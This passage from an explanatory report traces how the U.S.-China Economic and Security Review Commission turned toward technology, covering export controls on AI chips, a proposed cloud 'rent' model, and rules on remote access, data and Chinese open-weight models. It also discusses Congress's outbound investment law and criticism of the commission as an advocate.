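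The 2017 chapter came before these laws, so they cannot explain it. The commission had already been asking for stricter investment screening. In 2016 it urged Congress to bar Chinese state-owned enterprises from acquiring control of American companies, and in 2017 it proposed a broader revision of the screening law. Congress expanded reviews but did not adopt the ban. Many others also wanted stricter screening, so the timing does not prove that the commission persuaded Congress. The laws probably helped keep the commission's attention on technology after 2018, because they gave the government new powers whose use the commission could examine.

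### How far fusion reaches

A policy of fusion does not guarantee that civilian and military organisations work well together. In 2002 the USCC reported that twenty years of reform had brought China's defence companies only limited success, notably in missiles. They were overstaffed and poorly managed, and had trouble turning Chinese chip designs into reliable weapons. The Strategy Bridge suggested that the creation of a central commission in 2017 may have been a sign that the policy needed stronger leadership. Beijing would have had less need for the commission if companies had already been sharing their best work with the military.

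Critics of broad restrictions object to treating every Chinese firm as part of the military. A company may sell only to consumers, or may avoid defence work because it wants foreign customers. Restrictions on such a company cost American exporters sales, may do little for security, and can help Chinese competitors. In 2007, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission described this effect in optoelectronics, which includes fibre optics and night-vision sensors. US controls kept American companies out of part of the Chinese market, which gave China an incentive to develop its own industry. Chinese exports in the field grew by 159% between 2001 and 2005, although the controls were only one reason.

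The best reply is that military-civil fusion can be dangerous even when it is incomplete. A weapons programme may need only one good supplier or university laboratory, and an American seller often cannot tell which customers have military partners. Secrecy makes this harder, because a customer with no known military ties may have ties that nobody has found. The Chinese state can also use credit, contracts and regulation to put pressure on a company that would prefer to stay out of defence work.

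This reply justifies close scrutiny of technologies with serious military uses, even when the buyer is a civilian, but not a presumption that every Chinese company supplies the armed forces. The risk from a sale depends on what the product can do, who can access it and whether China could easily obtain it elsewhere. A maker of household appliances and a laboratory that shares a powerful computer with a missile institute may operate under the same national policy, but only the laboratory gives the military a capability that an export control might usefully deny.

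## Semiconductors, artificial intelligence and export controls

The commission was already interested in chips in 2002, but AI has made them much more important. Developers train a large AI model by running thousands of specialised chips together for weeks or months, and they need more chips to run the finished model for users. The supply of computing power, or compute, limits how capable a company can make its models and how widely people can use them.

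Chips are also easier to control than most of what AI depends on because they have to be physically shipped, while an engineer can change jobs or email an algorithm abroad. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the best AI chips, and a Taiwanese company manufactures them on machines that come mainly from the United States, Japan and the Netherlands. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party argued that China has some of the world's best AI engineers but cannot make leading chips at the scale or quality it needs because its chipmaking equipment is weak.

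In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted exports to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. The rules applied to civilian as well as military buyers, so officials no longer had to predict whether a civilian buyer, such as a university, would later share its computer with a missile developer. Officials still had to stop smuggling, and the rules did not prevent Chinese companies from remotely using chips in other countries.

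### From a review to a new agency

A year later, the USCC's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's Recommendations* for 2023 proposed that government auditors evaluate within 180 days whether the new export controls were working, with yearly updates. The auditors would examine whether China could still buy advanced chips or learn to make them, how much allied governments and companies were cooperating, and how China was getting around the controls.

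The commission also asked Congress to hold hearings on a single export licensing system that would combine the Commerce Department's dual-use list with the State Department's munitions list. It thought a single system might help officials enforce controls on particular buyers in countries such as China, where it is hard to find out who owns a company. It left open which department should run the system and which technologies it should cover.

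In 2024 the commission proposed a task force led by the president's national security adviser, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Congressional Panel Calls for New Mechanisms to Bolster Export Controls on China* (2024). Five departments and the intelligence agencies would assess existing export controls and advise on new ones. The commission also wanted a new office to restrict American investment in Chinese technology.

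Its best-known proposal that year was a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as AI at least as good as humans at every cognitive task. Congress would fund multiyear contracts for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the Defense Department would give their supplies its highest priority rating. Jacob Helberg, a commissioner who also advised the head of the software company Palantir, defended the idea to Reuters when the report came out. He said that China was racing toward AGI and that the first countries to exploit rapid technological change can shift the balance of power. His case depends on how hard China was racing, and a commission staff paper later emphasised a different Chinese strategy, based on cheap open models and their wide use in industry. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang objected in *Superintelligence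 Strategy* (2025) that China was unlikely to accept such a project and might sabotage it.

By 2025 the commission was more worried about enforcement. It concluded that China and Russia were successfully evading American export controls and sanctions, and that responsibility was spread over too many agencies. In the USCC's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* (2025), it proposed to merge them into one "economic statecraft entity":

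1. Congress would bring together BIS, the Treasury office that runs sanctions, the State Department's office for export control cooperation and the Defense Department's technology security agency.
2. The new body would join the intelligence community, so that its staff could see current intelligence on smuggling networks and share some of it with companies.
3. It would receive law enforcement powers comparable to those the Treasury uses for financial sanctions.
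4. Its head would report to a single cabinet official or to the president.

The commission left the choice of department to Congress and expected the merger to take several years. In the meantime, it wanted to strengthen BIS by giving it its own intelligence unit and rewarding people who report violations. It also wanted BIS to replace the "presumption of denial" for certain exports to China, which still lets applicants try to persuade officials to approve a sale, with a "policy of denial". BIS would then bar exports of certain chips that it considered potentially harmful to national security, according to Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025).

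### Selling chips or renting them out

The 2025 recommendations also included two ways to keep control of a chip after it leaves the factory. Under the first, BIS would use its existing powers to require tracking technology on export-controlled advanced chips, so that officials could find out if a chip sold to, say, a Malaysian company had ended up in China.

The second was to rent out computing power instead of selling the hardware. The USCC called this a move from a "sell" model to a "rent" model. A Chinese company that wanted to train an AI model would go through these steps:

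1. BIS sets a performance threshold. Chips above it that are not banned from export altogether are available only through the cloud, meaning over a network from someone else's data centre.
2. The company applies to a cloud provider that operates under a special exception to the licensing rules.
3. The provider checks who the customer is, much as a bank does before it opens an account.
4. The company sends its data and software to the provider's machines and receives the results, but never holds the chips.
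5. If the provider suspects military use or espionage, it reports the customer to BIS.

If Chinese customers rented computing power instead of buying chips, a provider could cut off their access by closing their accounts, whereas a government can do little about a chip already in a Chinese laboratory. Renting would also keep American companies in the Chinese market. But a customer could download a trained model and keep it after the account was closed. A university could also rent computing power honestly and pass the results to a weapons institute. The provider would see more than an inspector who visits once a year, but it would still have to recognise military work submitted by a civilian customer.

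On 16 November 2026, two days before the commission published its latest annual report, the Commerce Department issued a rule on remote access. It was meant to stop Chinese AI companies and other restricted users from reaching advanced American chips over a network, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). Chinese companies had been using Nvidia chips in Malaysia and elsewhere without importing them. Data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies now need licences for their advanced chips, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* by the law firm Morrison Foerster (November 2026).

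The commission and the Commerce Department agreed that remote use of powerful chips needs control, but the commission's plan was more permissive in one respect. It would have let approved Chinese customers rent the chips under supervision, while the department's rule requires a licence before a data centre can serve Chinese companies on a large scale. The plan and the rule could work together, because the commission's cloud exception would have little purpose if renting chips abroad needed no licence. How restrictive the rule is in practice depends largely on how readily Commerce grants licences.

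The Commerce Department approved direct sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China in six months, according to a House committee cited in CNA's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). The approved buyers included companies on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military-backed companies. Approval does not mean the chips were delivered, but approving sales on this scale was far from the policy of denial that the commission had recommended a year earlier.

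### Data, open models and scarce chips in 2026

The technology part of the 2026 annual report has two chapters, one on data and one on the AI stack. The commission had not treated data as a major subject before, and it prepared with a hearing on 30 April, recorded in the USCC's *Taking a Bigger Byte* (2026), and a staff brief in August. The brief, the USCC's *How China Is Turning Data into Capital* (2026), explains that data matters more than it used to because AI developers have used most of the open web for training. A company can now gain an advantage from data that others cannot copy from a website, such as records of how a factory's machines behave. China has designed data exchanges, accounting rules and industrial programmes to make such data available.

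*Two Loops* (Luong 2026), a paper by a commission analyst, described how most Chinese AI laboratories publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Developers had built more than 100,000 variants of the Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba. The paper also described a cycle in the physical economy, in which Chinese factories, warehouses and robots use these cheap models and produce new data that developers use to improve them. Export controls on chips make it harder to train the most advanced models but are poorly suited to stopping the collection of factory data.

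The commission's 2026 recommendations on data concern Americans' information. Radio Free Asia, whose full funding the commission had asked Congress to restore in 2025, reported that the commission proposed a "US data initiative" to coordinate how the federal government manages its data. Data brokers would need a person's consent to sell or share personal information, and even with consent they could not transfer sensitive data to anyone under the jurisdiction of China or another foreign adversary.

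The commission proposed requiring an independent security assessment and a time-limited authorisation before anyone used a Chinese open-weight model in critical infrastructure such as the electricity grid, in national security work or with sensitive personal data. A small company that used such a model to draft advertisements would presumably need no authorisation. The commission also wanted clearer disclosure of where models come from.

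Two days later, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a joint report with another House committee that supports part of this approach. It found that Chinese open-weight models are already widely used in the American economy and that much of this use is hard to track. It also identified a difficulty for the commission's plan, which is that the models' behaviour and security can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect. The committees found no American open-weight alternative that matches the Chinese models on cost and performance, so businesses will keep choosing the Chinese models for uses the commission would leave unregulated.

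The chip recommendation has a different aim from earlier controls. The commission wants Congress to amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 so that companies exporting advanced AI chips to China must certify that the sale will not use up manufacturing or AI capacity the United States needs. The certification would cover advanced silicon wafers, the fast memory that AI chips require, and the specialised packaging that joins the parts.

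The certificate requirement is partly a response to a chip shortage. CNAS's *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026) found that chip production had become a binding constraint on the growth of AI computing and that new factories take years to build. If a manufacturer can make only a fixed number of chips, each one it sells to China is one an American customer cannot have. An honest exporter might therefore find the certificate almost impossible to sign until supply recovered, when signing would become easy. The certificate would protect American access to chips, but it would do little to show whether a particular sale helped the Chinese military.

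### The Chinese military's search for Nvidia chips

According to the Taiwanese news site Newtalk, the commission's 2026 report cites procurement records from 2019 to 2025 in which organisations linked to the Chinese military repeatedly sought Nvidia's A100, H100, H800 and H200 chips for cybersecurity, nuclear simulation and AI development. Northwestern Polytechnical University, which is under US sanctions, recently bought H200 chips and also rented computing power. The commission was already concerned about nuclear simulation in 2002.

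A procurement notice shows what an organisation wanted to buy, but the organisation may not have received it. The university's purchase is stronger evidence because the university obtained the chips. AsiaOne's *China seeks advanced Nvidia chips for AI weapons despite US curbs* (2026), a Reuters story, reported that Chinese computing projects worth more than $3 billion used restricted Nvidia chips, although Nvidia says export controls have effectively shut it out of China's AI data-centre market. The total includes non-military projects.

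The commission believes the controls have nevertheless had a large effect. It found that chips from the Chinese companies Huawei and Cambricon still trail those from the American companies Nvidia and AMD. China is also behind in advanced manufacturing, memory, chipmaking tools and the software that programmers use with Nvidia chips. The commission concluded that China has far less computing power than the United States, mainly because of the American chip controls (Stan, 2026, *US commission says China's military is seeking Nvidia's most advanced chips*).

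The Chinese military's continued interest in Nvidia chips supports this view, since it would have less reason to evade American rules if Chinese chips were just as good. But the compute gap is measured for the country as a whole. An AI company may need a hundred thousand chips to train a leading model, while a research institute may need only a few hundred to simulate a weapon or adapt an existing model for drones. Controls can therefore slow China's AI industry without stopping a military laboratory from getting the chips it needs.

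Charles Wessner of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, argues in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* (2026) that controls can delay China but cannot secure lasting American leadership, and that they should accompany sustained investment in American innovation. The commission agrees at least on the need for investment, and its 2025 recommendations included public finance for advanced manufacturing and a national goal for quantum computing by 2030. Its proposals clearly favour strict enforcement of controls over bargaining with China about them. The Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, describes a choice between these two approaches but considers a middle path more likely.

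### Counting chapters and recommendations

Chapter counts give a rough measure of how much the commission's attention has changed. In the table below, a chapter counts as technology only if technology or data is its main subject.

| Annual report | Chapters | Mainly technology | Where the subject appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 10 | 1 | Technology transfer and military purchases |
| 2017 | 4 | 1 | China's high-tech development |
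| 2019 | 6 | 0 | A section on emerging technology and military-civil fusion, inside a chapter on competition |
| 2024 | 10 | 1 | Competition in emerging technologies |
| 2026 | 10 | 2 | Data; the AI stack |

By this measure, technology rose only from one chapter in ten to two. Two of the 2026 chapters are still mainly economic, one on the year's trade relations and one on commodities markets. The method is crude, since it gives a zero for 2019 even though the commission held a hearing on military-civil fusion that year and wrote about it at length.

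The commission's 2023 recommendations reflect more of the shift toward technology than the chapters that produced them. None of those four chapters was mainly about technology. But when classified by what they would directly change, eight of the 30 recommendations concerned technology, five concerned trade or finance, and 17 concerned other subjects, such as Taiwan and Chinese influence abroad. Some were hard to classify, such as a request for a security review of Chinese electronics that could lead to tariffs.

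This count has its own weakness, because it weights every recommendation equally. The tenth recommendation of 2025 contained five measures on export controls, including chip tracking and the rental plan, but it counts once, the same as a request for a classified briefing.

### Influence on Congress

Congress eventually passed a law on American investment in Chinese technology, which makes the issue a useful test of the commission's influence. In 2021 the commission suggested that Congress screen the relocation of critical production to China. In 2024 it went further and proposed an Outbound Investment Office that would ban American investment in listed technologies, expand the list to match export controls, and require investors to report deals in other sectors.

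President Donald Trump signed the annual defence authorisation act on 18 December 2025. It included the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act, which gave the Treasury a legal basis to prohibit some American investments in Chinese technology and require notice of others. The investment act covers chips, AI and quantum technology, among other fields.

The law resembles what the commission had asked for, but many others had worked on the same idea. Senators John Cornyn and Bob Casey introduced a screening bill in May 2021, before the commission published that year's report. The Senate voted 91 to 6 for a notification requirement in July 2023, and President Joe Biden ordered restrictions the following month. The Treasury's rules took effect in January 2025. The commission probably helped keep Congress's attention on the subject and gave supporters a bipartisan endorsement, but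 Congress could well have passed the law without the commission's help.

### Adviser or advocate

Critics see the commission more as a participant in the policy debate than as a neutral fact-finder. *Tightening Export Controls Among Recommendations of Annual China Report*, by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, describes it as known for a "generally hardline stance" and for relatively aggressive proposals. Some commissioners also have business interests in the technologies they discuss. Helberg was advising Palantir's chief executive when the commission proposed large government contracts for AI companies, and Mike Kuiken sits on an advisory council at Anthropic.

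The commission's members come from both parties, and the Tribune's *US-China Commission flags 10 urgent recommendations for US Congress* noted that they adopted the 2025 report unanimously. This agreement among all twelve members is the commission's best answer to its critics, because it makes the report unlikely to be partisan. Anyone can also check the report's evidence in the hearing transcripts.

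However, a unanimous vote by the commission may reflect a view that both parties already hold rather than neutrality, since both have become more suspicious of China and their leaders choose the commissioners. Congress also asked the commission for recommendations, which require political judgement. Sceptics can examine the procurement records for Nvidia chips as evidence, but the commission is one of the advocates in the debate over whether the United States should respond with a ban, a rental scheme or a certificate.
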